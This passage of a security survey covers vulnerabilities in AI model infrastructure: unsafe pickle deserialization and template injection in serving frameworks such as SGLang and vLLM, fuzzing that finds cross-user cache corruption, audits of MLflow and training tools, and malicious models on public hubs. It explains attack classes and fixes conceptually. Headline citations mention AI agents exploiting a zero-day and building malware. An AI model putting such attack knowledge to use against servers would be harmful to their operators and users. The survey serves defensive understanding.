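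They discussed two stronger remedies. The first was to replace pickle with msgpack, which removes the danger because its messages can't contain instructions. But msgpack can't directly hold some of the objects that SGLang sends, such as tensors, the arrays of numbers that models compute with, so each component would need its own conversion. The second was NVIDIA's approach, in which the sender attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks the code before loading anything. This is easier to add to existing messages, but it keeps pickle, and every machine in the cluster has to hold the key. An intruder on one machine could presumably still attack the rest, which is the situation NVD describes for vLLM.

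On 27 March the project merged a fix for only the crash-report script flaw, the least exposed of the three, and left the two network flaws for later changes. CERT/CC, which revised its note on 7 April, considers all three addressed in version 0.5.10. In April, a developer found that a merge on one branch had silently dropped 137 lines, including the safe-loading function from the March fix, although the main version of the code still had it.

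CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) followed on 18 May, more than six weeks after CERT/CC had notified the maintainers, who had again neither responded nor released a patch. One of the two deserialization flaws it describes was in the same image and video component, close to the one Orca had found. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the same kind of flaw in a backup system for very large models.

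On 30 July, CERT/CC published six more vulnerabilities. One let an outsider bypass SGLang's restricted version of pickle because its list of forbidden types was incomplete, as the reviewer had predicted in March. Another was an SSRF flaw in the handling of image addresses. A third let an outsider copy all of a model's weights from a server whose operator had not set an access key. CERT/CC reported no patches for any of the six.

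CERT/CC published 14 SGLang vulnerabilities between March and July 2026, including the chat-template flaw described below. Eight were unsafe deserialization, and there was one each of path traversal, SSRF and template injection. The number partly reflects attention, since people look for more flaws once one is published. Antiproof, a security firm, had independently found Orca's first flaw and reported it to the maintainers the day before Orca published. Two teams found the same bug within five weeks, which suggests that it was not hard to find. By July the maintainers had begun to move SGLang's internal messages from pickle to msgpack, but pickle was still the default.

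### The mistake in other projects

Three more projects disclosed flaws of this kind in the second half of 2026. LMDeploy, another serving framework, used the same ZeroMQ convenience function as Llama Stack. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-76850* (2026), a record dated 19 August, explains that LMDeploy checked the type of each incoming object only after pickle had rebuilt it, when any hostile code would already have run. The developers switched to JSON and now check each message against a fixed structure before using it, which HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* calls the correct fix for this class of bug.

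LightLLM had the flaw twice in 2026. Both times, its server accepted pickled data from the network without authentication. NVD's *CVE-2026-26220*, from February, covers versions up to 1.1.0. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026), from 14 September, covers a different component in versions up to 1.2.0 and listed no fixed version when it was published.

LMCache stores intermediate results of a model's calculations so that servers can reuse them. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), published on 16 October, LMCache already used msgpack, a safe format, for messages between its processes, but its developers had brought the danger back by adding a special type whose contents went to pickle. Version 0.5.6 fixed CVE-2026-105192 by removing pickle and accepting only a closed list of types. It also stopped the official containers from running with full administrator rights.

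The patch CERT/CC drafted for SGLang in March had a similar gap, because it fell back to pickle whenever msgpack failed to read a message. Orca thought this acceptable for a transition because the patch also limited connections to the same machine. vLLM's newer engine also uses msgpack and logs a warning if an operator turns on its insecure option. Developers evidently find it hard to give up pickle completely, so a reviewer who sees msgpack in the code needs to check what happens to objects it can't handle.

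OffSeq's LMCache record lists missing authentication as the only bug class, so a count of unsafe deserialization bugs by label would leave it out.

These records don't show whether anybody copied code. LightLLM received its pickles over WebSocket instead of ZeroMQ, so its developers are unlikely to have copied one of the ZeroMQ files. LMDeploy called a function available to any ZeroMQ user, so its developers could have written the call without copying from another framework. LMCache's arrangement appears in none of the ShadowMQ projects. All three teams most likely made the mistake independently, though only a comparison of the code histories could settle it. That would fit the pattern Dong and colleagues found in their wider sample.

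### Chat templates without a sandbox

The template engine's sandbox is the main protection against a hostile chat template. In 2024, researchers disclosed a template injection flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running models from Python programs (CVE-2024-34359, nicknamed "Llama Drama"). Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760 SGLang vulnerability analysis and mitigation* puts SGLang's April 2026 flaw in the same class.

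CERT/CC published the SGLang flaw on 20 April and credited Stuart Beck with reporting it. The flaw was in the code for reranking, which sorts documents by their relevance to a query. That code created its template engine without the sandbox. If an operator loaded a model with a hostile template and somebody then used reranking, the template could run code on the server.

The hostile template is stored as text in a GGUF file, a common format for model weights and settings. An operator who had followed the usual advice and refused all pickled models would therefore still have been vulnerable.

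CERT/CC recommended switching to the sandboxed version of the same template engine, a very small code change. It received neither a reply nor a patch from the maintainers before publication. On 29 April, nine days after publication, the project merged a community contribution that made this change, and version 0.5.11 includes it. There is no sign that SGLang's developers took the vulnerable code from llama-cpp-python. Both projects needed to fill in a template, and the ordinary version of the engine does that well unless the template is malicious.

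The nine days suggest that the maintainers had failed to answer private reports more than they had refused to fix the code. The public discussion of the pickle flaws also supports this. CERT/CC's coordinator joined it after the merge, thanked the developers, and asked for somebody to represent SGLang in future cases before they became public. Private coordination exists so that a patch is ready when a flaw becomes public, and SGLang's users had no such patch in April, May and July.

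### Explanations for the recurrence

Oligo emphasizes copied code as the explanation, and it accounts well for SGLang and Max Server. Copying also helps explain why repairs didn't spread. When a project replaces or retires a vulnerable file, the copies in other projects stay unchanged, and an advisory for vLLM gives SGLang's users no reason to act. But copying explains only part of the ShadowMQ group and probably none of the three later cases.

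Convenient tools with unsafe defaults better explain the flaws that nobody copied. Orca calls pickle "the path of least resistance" for projects that care mostly about model performance. The ZeroMQ function uses pickle under another name, so a developer who calls it may never see the warning in Python's documentation. Oligo complains that documentation rarely warns about functions like this one, and adds that AI coding tools tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. The template flaw has the same cause, because the engine's default version has no sandbox.

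Example configurations can undo a safe default. CERT/CC describes the scheduler in SGLang's image and video component as open to the network by default. Antiproof found that the code accepted connections only from the same machine by default, but every serving example in the official installation guide opened the server to all networks. Most people start from the examples, so CERT/CC's description seems fair in practice.

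Software performance is a weaker explanation. SGLang's restricted loader added 4 to 22 per cent to the loading time of medium and large messages, but the increase is a fraction of a microsecond in a process where the network and the model take milliseconds or more. These figures come from the contributor who proposed the change and cover only the restricted loader; nobody in the discussion measured msgpack. Fast development is a more plausible cause. vLLM's maintainers rejected a repair as too invasive, and SGLang's chose the smallest one because the full one meant rewriting several components. A team that adds major features every few weeks will be tempted to put off such work.

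Thin maintenance explains why flaws last better than it explains why they exist. Meta, NVIDIA and Modular, which have products to protect, fixed their flaws promptly, while Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project, still had no fix by November 2025. Yet SGLang doesn't seem to lack developers, since six people discussed a single security fix in little more than a week. It had nobody whose job was to answer security reports. This judgement rests on a few individual cases and may not hold for the field.

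### Channels meant to be private

The maintainers' response to much of this is that outsiders were never supposed to reach these connections. One SGLang maintainer approved the pickle fix but added that serving software usually runs on a guarded network, and that "the security issues are not as severe as depicted in the CVE". vLLM's maintainers take the same position in their security documentation. They tell operators to put a cluster's machines on an isolated network and block every incoming connection except the one for users' requests. They also write that PyTorch listens on all network interfaces and that this behavior is known and intentional.

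This is a reasonable way to divide the work, and it makes several of the severity scores look too high. Orca itself points out that an ordinary text-only SGLang server exposed neither of the network flaws Orca found. Checking every internal message also takes effort, and many kinds of cluster software rely on a private network in the same way.

The software did not always stay within the network boundary it relied on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* describes a vLLM channel that listened on all interfaces even when the operator specified a private address, because PyTorch ignored the address. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) reports that the main machine of a vLLM cluster did the same with another channel. Orca found that SGLang's image and video component had an address setting, but the code never used it. An operator could have configured all three correctly and still have depended entirely on a firewall.

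Operators make mistakes too, such as leaving connections open to the internet. Oligo searched the public internet and found thousands of open ZeroMQ connections, some of which clearly belonged to working model servers. The number of vulnerable AI servers among them is unknown. It is above zero but below the total, because ZeroMQ has many other uses. Attackers have targeted exposed serving software.

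The safest default is to accept connections only from the same machine. This works for a small model on one server, but a large model needs several machines that connect over a network, so the operators with the most to lose can't use it. OffSeq notes that a default installation of LMCache on one machine was safe from outsiders, but that clusters often listened on addresses other machines could reach.

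Even vLLM's user-facing server is not secure on its own. Its documentation warns that the access key protects only some of the server's functions, and that the unprotected ones include some that control the running model. It recommends putting a gateway in front of the server that allows requests only to approved functions. vLLM also loads files from its cache folders without verifying them, although some of the file formats can run code, so operators have to keep anyone untrusted from writing to those folders. The documentation explains these limits clearly enough that a careful reader can build a secure system, but they have to add most of the protections themselves.

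### Failures particular to model serving

A private network does not protect against an attacker who is an ordinary customer. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, looked for flaws that such a customer could trigger with valid requests. Their tool, GRIEF, is a fuzzer, a program that generates large numbers of varied inputs and checks for failures. GRIEF varies a schedule of requests, including when each starts, which overlap and which the customer cancels, whereas most fuzzers vary a single file or message.

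The timing matters because a model server processes many users' requests in one batch to make full use of the hardware. It also keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results from text it has already processed, and reuses them when another request begins with the same words. Both techniques save a lot of computation, but they also make different users' requests share memory and processing time.

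Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang with a very small model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed 10 of them, and two have CVEs. The breakdown by type adds up to only 13: seven cases of corrupted shared state (all confirmed by developers), four severe slowdowns and two crashes.

To test how corruption affects users, the researchers gave a larger model math problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, then alongside a normal request, and then alongside a request designed to trigger the flaw, with ten trials of each. The answers were stable in the first two conditions. In the third, some were wrong but still fluent and well organized, and no error message appeared. When the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed identical to the last bit. An attacker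 could therefore corrupt a stranger's answer but apparently could not control its content, which distinguishes this flaw from prompt injection.

Eight clients of a vLLM server normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer. A ninth client then repeatedly sent one kind of permitted request, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 requests from the other eight clients received the first piece of an answer, after a typical wait of 19 seconds. The server reported no error, and service returned to normal once the ninth client stopped.

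GRIEF found a crash in SGLang within about two minutes. It was triggered by a sequence of requests that were each valid on their own but together left the server with a wrong record of its loaded adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task. The server kept answering requests for a while before it crashed, so its logs looked normal until then.

GRIEF could find only the kinds of failure its makers designed it to detect, so the 15 findings don't show how common these flaws are compared with unsafe deserialization. The findings also come from tests with one small model on a single graphics processor. But GRIEF found them in only eight hours per framework, which suggests that nobody had tested this behaviour thoroughly before.

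Even these mistakes are broadly old, since programmers have struggled with shared caches and timing bugs for as long as computers have had multiple users. Their particular form is new, and so is part of the harm, because a wrong answer from a model is much harder to notice than a corrupted file. They are also harder to fix. A developer can replace pickle with JSON or turn on a template sandbox, but no similarly simple change keeps one user's cached results out of another's answer, and a test that sends one request at a time will never reveal the problem.

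## Audits of training and model-management tools

Before a serving framework loads a model, a training framework runs the calculations that train it, an experiment tracker records each run's settings, data and results, and a registry stores the finished versions. JFrog audited a range of these tools in 2024, and the classes of bugs it found have continued to appear in them since.

### JFrog's audit

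JFrog's researchers spent several months of 2024 searching open-source machine learning projects for bugs, and reported 22 vulnerabilities in 15 projects. JFrog does not give its criteria for choosing the projects. It already considered the field immature, so its researchers presumably looked where they expected to find bugs. JFrog also sells security products, so it has a reason to publicize alarming results, but fixes from several of the projects confirm that the bugs were real.

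Two posts, from November and December 2024, describe 12 of the 22 flaws. These 12 affect nine projects. Six are path traversal flaws and two are access control failures. The other four are an unsafe deserialization flaw, a command injection flaw, a cross-site scripting flaw, and a flaw that involves running code written by a model. According to Information Security Buzz, the November post covered the most severe server-side flaws, so these proportions may not hold for all 22.

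One of the path traversal flaws was in Weave, a Weights & Biases toolkit for tracking and evaluating language-model applications. Weave checked that a requested file was in the permitted folder before working out where the file name led, so an ordinary user could read any file on the server. One of those files held access keys in plain text, which the user could use to become an administrator. The Hacker News lists the flaw with a severity score of 8.8 and a fix in version 0.50.8.

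Mage AI, a tool for building data pipelines, had three path traversal flaws that let people with view-only accounts read text files anywhere on the server. In one case the developers had written a check, but it did nothing when the platform was set up for several projects. Separately, a deleted user's access token kept working for up to 30 days and could be used to open a command line on the server, even if that user had never had such access before.

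The PyTorch flaw involved TorchScript, a format that stores a model as a program. JFrog found that a TorchScript file could overwrite other files on disk even when the user had turned on PyTorch's restricted loading mode, because the overwriting happened when somebody used the model, after loading had finished. MLeap, a library for deploying models, had an older kind of path traversal flaw. It unpacked zipped models without checking where it would write each file.

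JFrog concludes from these last two cases that nobody should load an untrusted model, even in safetensors or another supposedly safe format. The advice is prudent, but it is broader than the evidence, because neither case involved a flaw in safetensors. TorchScript files contain programs, and the MLeap bug was in handling the archive around the model.

The unsafe deserialization was in H2O, a machine learning platform written in Java. When a user imported a model, H2O rebuilt some of its settings with Java's built-in deserialization, which can run code much as pickle does. Teams can therefore have this problem even if they don't use Python.

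MLflow recipes are folders of files that define a training pipeline. When a recipe failed, MLflow put the error message into a web page without neutralizing any script it contained. If the user had opened the recipe in JupyterLab, a notebook program that runs in a browser, the script could then run Python code, according to SC Media's *ML clients, ‘safe’ model formats exploitable through open-source AI vulnerabilities*.

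ZenML makes software for managing training pipelines and also sells it as a hosted service. In the hosted version, someone with permission only to view a customer's server could become its administrator, with access to stored passwords and models. ZenML fixed the flaw promptly. The flaw received no CVE because it was in a cloud service, so it would not appear in any of the vulnerability counts, and the public record probably understates the problems in hosted tools.

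### MLflow since the audit

Of these tools, MLflow has the longest public record of vulnerabilities. It is also very widely used, with 30 million downloads a month (Ahmed, 2026, *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow*), and has drawn a lot of attention from bounty hunters. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists eight path traversal advisories from 2024, two from 2025 and four from the first half of 2026. A few describe nearly the same bug, but path traversal bugs have clearly kept appearing after many fixes.

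Some of those fixes left the repaired code vulnerable. One of the 2024 flaws bypassed a fix from 2023, and others that year reached the same result through different parts of a URL. The function that registers a new model version had a path traversal flaw in 2024 and another in 2026, because one type of request skipped the check. The 2026 flaw let people without an account read files from the server.

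MLflow's developers also had to fix SSRF twice. MLflow can notify another server when something happens, and it originally sent these messages to any address a user supplied. GitLab lists version 3.9.0 as the fix. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849*, later versions checked the address a user entered but not the addresses it redirected to, and they looked up the site's IP address again after the check. The new flaw was worse because an attacker didn't need an account. Version 3.15.0 fixed it. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw to steal cloud credentials by 20 August 2026.

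Two more flaws let other users of the same machine write to MLflow's temporary folders. Version 3.4.0 fixed this for the folder where MLflow sets up Python environments. Version 3.11.0 fixed it for the folders for shared temporary files and downloaded models, where another user could have replaced a model's files before MLflow loaded them. These flaws matter much more on a shared cluster than on a personal laptop.

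For a long time, developers of training and model-management tools did not regard unsafe deserialization as something to fix. GitLab's list has nine advisories on it from 2024, most for models from a particular library, such as PyTorch or scikit-learn. JFrog's *From MLOps to MLOops* describes the developers' usual reasoning, which is that Python's documentation already warns about pickle and that a library that must load pickles would lose its function if it stopped. The developers of Apache Spark, a data-processing system with its own machine learning library, likewise tell users that loading a model is equivalent to running code.

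MLflow has since moved away from that position. *pypi mlflow 3.11.1* describes new ways to save models without pickle, which MLflow plans to make the default. Releasebot's *MLflow Release Notes* records a later setting that refuses all code supplied with a model, replacing one that covered only pickle. The broader setting is better because a model can bring code in other ways. In 2026, for example, MLflow had a flaw in which a model's list of required packages could run commands on the machine that deployed it.

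Fixes also took time to reach users. The Zero Day Initiative (2026), a disclosure programme run by the security company Trend Micro, published one path traversal flaw in MLflow on 13 February 2026, 197 days after a researcher reported it in July 2025. Such delays are common in coordinated disclosure, but until then MLflow server operators had no public warning of a flaw that let a stranger run code.

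### NVIDIA's training frameworks

NVIDIA publishes two open-source frameworks for training large models. Megatron-LM trains language models across many graphics processors, and NeMo is a broader toolkit for building and adapting models. Both have needed repeated fixes to how they load checkpoints.

NVIDIA's notices are brief, so the table below also draws on copies and summaries published by other organizations. These include *NVIDIA (Megatron LM) Products March 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) from the South Korean security company AhnLab, *Security Updates* (2026) from the UAE Cyber Security Council, and *NVIDIA Megatron-LM load_base_checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) from the vulnerability databases CVELogic and vuln.today.

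| Published | Framework | Flaw | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | NeMo | Unsafe deserialization | 25.02 | AhnLab |
| June 2025 | Megatron-LM | Code injection through malicious files (two flaws) | 0.12.1 | AhnLab |
| September 2025 | Megatron-LM | Code injection in four scripts | 0.12.3 and 0.13.1 | AhnLab |
| December 2025 | NeMo | Unsafe deserialization | 2.5.3 | INCIBE |
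| February 2026 | Megatron-LM | Unsafe deserialization of checkpoints | 0.14.0 | vuln.today |
| February 2026 | NeMo | Unsafe deserialization | 2.6.1 | INCIBE |
| March 2026 | NeMo | Code execution through checkpoint loading | 2.6.2 | CVELogic |
| March 2026 | Megatron-LM | Code execution through checkpoint loading (two flaws) | 0.15.3 | AhnLab |
| June 2026 | NeMo | Unsafe deserialization | 2.7.3 | UAE Cyber Security Council |

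NVIDIA fixed unsafe deserialization in NeMo four times in about fourteen months, not counting the checkpoint flaw of March 2026. Megatron-LM 0.14.0 fixed unsafe checkpoint loading, and version 0.15.3 fixed checkpoint loading again. It isn't clear whether the later flaws got around earlier fixes or were in code that nobody had reviewed. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24150* and OSV's *CVE-2026-24152* (2026) describe the two March flaws in Megatron-LM with the same two sentences from NVIDIA, which give no cause beyond "a vulnerability in checkpoint loading". A user can tell from this which version to install, but not whether the next release is likely to need the same fix.

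The severity scores are not much more informative. The second of those March flaws has a score of 7.8. Its ratings match those of the Artifactory flaw, which scored 8.8, except that NVIDIA marked the attacker as local instead of coming over the network. This lowers one factor from 0.85 to 0.55:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.83

With the same impact of 5.87, the sum is just over 7.7 and rounds up to 7.8. CVSS generally treats a malicious file that somebody has to open as a local attack. That label makes sense for a document on an office computer, but it is little reassurance in a training pipeline, where files arrive from other machines all day and jobs open them automatically. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025120209* (2025) even rates the February checkpoint flaw in Megatron-LM as low severity, although its CVSS score is also 7.8.

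Users may not install a patch after it is published. In its *Security Notice*, Singapore's national supercomputing centre (NSCC) asked users to upgrade NeMo and NeMo Curator, a related tool for preparing training data, by 8 October 2025. People often install their own copies of such software on a shared cluster, so the operator may only be able to ask them to upgrade.

### What audits leave out

Auditors choose which tools to examine, so a tool with no reported flaws may never have been audited. JFrog did not list any projects in which it looked and found nothing, so the 22 flaws it reported can't be turned into a rate.

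Auditors also choose which flaws to publish. JFrog's two posts leave out ten of the 22 it found. Smith (September 2026) pointed out in *Cycode's AI Scanner Found 38 Bugs in MLflow* that the security company Cycode had mentioned only one of the 38 MLflow bugs in its press release. Auditors can have good reasons to withhold flaws, such as waiting for a fix, but readers can't tell from one published bug how many others there are or how serious they are.

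Most audits test a standard installation, which may be more or less exposed than a company's own. Three MLflow advisories from 2023 on GitLab's list apply only where the operator has not restricted who can reach the server. A developer that keeps its tracker on a private network would be much safer from outsiders than the advisories' severity scores suggest. But several of the 2026 flaws affected servers with MLflow's password protection turned on, because MLflow failed to apply it to some functions, including one for running jobs. An auditor who tested only the default settings would have missed these flaws, and an operator who had turned on password protection might have missed them too.

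### Credentials and connections

CVSS rates the direct harm from a flaw, but attackers value these tools mainly for what they connect to. GitLab gives the path traversal flaw that MLflow fixed in version 3.10.0 a score of 7.5, with high impact on confidentiality and none on integrity, because an attacker could read files but not change them. The Weave flaw also only let attackers read files, but those files included an administrator's key that could be used to alter the stored models.

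Trackers, registries and pipeline tools all need passwords or keys for the systems around them. JFrog calls the registry the "single source of truth" for an organization's models, since engineers fetch models from it by name and version and assume they are getting the right ones. Data scientists often keep their registry credentials on the computers where they run notebooks. JFrog also found that many machine learning services effectively give every logged-in user administrator rights, and that some have no permission system. An attacker who gets in through one person's notebook, for example by exploiting the flaw in MLflow's recipes, could therefore change a model that the whole company uses.

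JFrog describes this chain as a possible attack and gives no real case of it. A company that issues credentials with narrow permissions would stop it early. But the attacks on MLflow in August 2026 were attempts to obtain credentials, which suggests that attackers also see these servers mainly as a way to reach other systems.

### From data loading to the registry

Frontier developers may not use any of these products, but they still have to load data and checkpoints, install packages, track experiments and store models. At each stage, an intruder could steal data or weights, or alter a model undetected. Theft and tampering often need different controls, because a measure that stops someone from changing a file may not stop them from copying it.

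Tools that gather and label data accept files, names and addresses from outside. Until version 3.9.11, Deep Lake, a database for AI data, passed the name of a dataset on the public site Kaggle into a system command, so a crafted name could run code. MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images, let people without an account write files anywhere on the server. Suriq's *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (2026) advises upgrading to version 0.8.8. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that attackers had used the flaw by November 2026.

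An intruder at this stage can copy the training data, which is valuable in itself. Changing the data may be worse, because this could affect every model later trained on it without causing any program to crash. Read-only storage is the most useful control against alteration. Once the data has arrived, training jobs and labelling tools should be able to read it but not overwrite it, and new labels should be stored separately. This does not prevent theft or help if the data was already bad when it arrived.

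**Checkpoint loading.** Code hidden in a checkpoint runs with the training job's permissions, so it can normally read the model weights and may be able to send them elsewhere. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) showed that a malicious pickle file can also alter the model it contains, harming the people who later use it. A team could then search its servers for an intruder and find nothing wrong.

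A data-only format prevents both of these attacks because it removes the hidden code. It doesn't guarantee that the numbers in the file are the ones the previous run saved, so a team also needs a signature that the loading machine checks before opening the file. Data-only formats are probably harder to adopt for checkpoints than for finished weights, because a checkpoint used to resume training also has to store the training program's state.

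Attackers don't always need to run code to steal checkpoints. Beta9 is open-source software that runs different customers' jobs on shared machines. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-120308* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw, with a severity score of 9.9, in how it attached storage to a customer's job. If such a system confuses one customer's folder with another's, checkpoints can leak regardless of their file format. The control is to give each job a separate identity and have the storage system itself enforce it, so that it refuses access when the path is wrong.

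Installing a package often runs its code, and the machine that installs it may hold cloud credentials or have access to weights, which an attacker could then steal. An attacker could also alter a library that the training code uses, affecting every run that depends on it. Signed packages and pinned versions limit alteration. To limit theft, a lab can install packages in advance on a machine that has no access to weights, under an identity used only for that job, and then copy the resulting environment to the training machines.

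The signing key should not be on the server that stores the packages, because package stores have bugs too. OpenAI's Matthew Bryant found a path traversal flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face involved a substituted image in OpenAI's package cache.

An experiment tracker may not hold any model weights, but a competitor would like to see its records of which data and settings a developer tried and what worked. The risk of someone altering those records is easier to overlook. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Mlflow package* describes a flaw that let any logged-in MLflow user add dataset records to another user's run. This would not change the model, but it could mislead anyone who later checked what data the model was trained on.

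The remedy is to give each run its own identity, which can write only to that run's record. The server has to enforce this limit in every function that can change a record. In the MLflow case, most functions blocked unauthorized changes, but one skipped the permission check. Developers who rely on these records for safety decisions could also copy them to read-only storage when a run ends, so that they can detect later changes by comparing the records with the copies.

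**Registry.** A flaw in the model registry gives an intruder the most, since the registry may hold every version of every model. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2651* (2026) describes a flaw in MLflow before version 3.10.0 that let users overwrite other users' stored files, including models. Machines that fetched an overwritten model by its usual name would have received the altered one. A developer can limit theft by giving each serving machine a separate identity that can fetch only the model it serves. Keeping finished versions in read-only storage makes them harder to replace.

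Signing artifacts is the strongest protection against alteration because it works whichever bug the intruder used. The training system should sign the model when training ends, and the machine that loads the model should check the signature. If the registry did both, an intruder who could replace a model could probably also sign the replacement.

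## Studies of shared model files and their safeguards

A signature lets a company confirm that a model is the one it trained, but does not help it judge a model from a stranger. Public hubs hold more than two million such models. Several research teams have measured how many shared models can run code on the machine that loads them and tested the safeguards that hubs and loading libraries offer.

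### Models that can run code

A shared model can include code in two main ways. It may come as a pickle file, or its repository (the folder of files behind the model's page on a hub) may contain ordinary Python files that the loading library runs, usually because the model has a new part that the library lacks. In Transformers, Hugging Face's main library for loading models, users allow this custom code to run with the setting trust_remote_code.

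Pickle is still very common. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, recorded the file formats of popular Hugging Face models ten times over about two years. Their last count, in March 2025, covered 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, and 44.9% of these contained a pickle file. Somewhere between 21% and 27% offered the model only as pickle. (Kellas and colleagues give the lower figure, but their count of 4,553 such repositories comes to the higher one.)

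Users downloaded repositories containing pickle files about 2.1 billion times a month, but this total overstates how many pickle files they opened. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also had a copy in safetensors, a data-only format, and many users probably loaded that copy instead. The other 400 million or so were of repositories with no safetensors copy. Both this number and the total were rising.

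*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measurement of custom code in model repositories. The researchers listed every model repository on five platforms and selected those that had the hub's custom-code tag or contained Python files with the names that loading libraries look for. On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) met at least one of these criteria. The total across the five platforms was about 46,000, but some of these are probably duplicates because one of the hubs, OpenCSG, copies repositories from other sites. Matching file names is also a loose test, so some of the selected models may not need their Python files to load.

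The 1.74% can't be compared directly with the 44.9% for pickle, because it covers every repository on Hugging Face, and only about one in a hundred of those has 1,000 downloads a month. A small share can also include important models. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1, one of the most prominent open models of 2025, to explain custom code. Nearly two thirds of the custom-code models on Hugging Face generate text.

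### What scans of the custom code flagged

Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from the selected repositories and kept the 67,009 that could run while a model loads. They then searched these files for risky code with Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL, and for known traces of malware with YARA. The last four columns below give the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool raised at least one alert.

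| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% | 0% | 11.5% |

Most of the individual alerts are minor or doubtful. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's alerts were for assert statements, which programmers use to check their own assumptions, and another 11% were for possible passwords in the code. Of CodeQL's alerts, 98% were for comparisons of secret values that might leak the secret through their timing. These alerts probably result from variable names, though Siddiq and colleagues take them as a sign of weak security habits. Tools of this kind identify secrets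 partly by variable names, and "token" is a common name for a login secret. In language-model code, a token is a piece of text, so a line that checks whether a sentence has ended can look like a password check.

Semgrep's results are more worrying. Unsafe deserialization made up 65% of the weaknesses it found on Hugging Face, and code that runs text as a program made up another 19%. These flaws matter mainly when the publisher is honest and somebody else supplies the file or text that the code handles, because a malicious publisher who can already send users Python code doesn't need a bug to attack them.

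Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of malware, and a tool's flag alone does not show that code is malicious. YARA, the only one of the four tools that looks for malware, mostly matched harmless things. On Hugging Face, 83% of its matches were for a marker of a 3D-drawing format and were probably due to chance. Others were for signs that a program checks whether it is running in a virtual machine. Malware often does this, but so does plenty of ordinary software. The researchers also tried four scanners that hubs use or that specialize in models, and these reported nothing in the code that runs during loading. These results are only modestly reassuring, because YARA recognizes only patterns already described, and the four scanners mostly examine model files instead of the Python code beside them.

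Other researchers have found clearly malicious models. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, cite earlier work in which three months of monitoring Hugging Face turned up 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts. Kellas and colleagues report that the payloads found in malicious pickles include programs that steal credentials, and that one study found a fivefold rise in the rate of malicious uploads in a year. On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported malicious models on Hugging Face, which disabled them the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

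By April 2025, Protect AI's scanner had flagged 51,700 models on Hugging Face as unsafe or suspicious, hundreds of times more than the 91. Protect AI's figure covers a longer period, but most of the gap is probably because it also includes code that could do harm but wasn't written to. Nobody knows the true number of malicious models, since both methods depend on recognizing known techniques.

### Loading mechanisms in five frameworks

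Digregorio and colleagues studied how well the software that opens these files protects its users. They reviewed the 13 methods of saving and loading models described in the documentation of five frameworks (Keras, TensorFlow, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost). Six of the 13 let a model file run code by design. The other seven offer some protection, and most of them do so by limiting what the file can hold. This is easiest for XGBoost because all its models have the same basic structure, so a file of plain data can describe one almost completely.

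Keras's safe mode and Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models, were supposed to restore a whole model, including its structure, without letting it run hostile code. Digregorio and colleagues manually reviewed the source code of both and found six previously unknown flaws, each of which let a model file run code of an attacker's choosing.

| Library | CVE | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
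| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 | Version 3.9 lets model files refer only to a short list of trusted modules |
| Keras | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | 8.6 | Stricter checks on what a file may use from those modules, and a list of forbidden functions |
| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | 7.3 | Version 3.11.3 extends safe mode to an older file format |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | 8.7 | Version 0.12.0 shows users everything they are approving |
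| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | 8.7 | Version 0.12.0 checks that what the user approved is what the library uses |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | 8.4 | Version 0.13.0 requires explicit permission before it opens a pickle |

Both libraries describe a model's structure in JSON, and their developers presented this data-only format as a reason to trust them. But the libraries used the JSON as instructions for rebuilding Python objects, so loading a file could still run code. All the fixes therefore changed the loader and left the format alone. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the more a model file can express, the more an attacker can do with it, whatever the format. This seems right, and explains why XGBoost is easier to secure than Keras.

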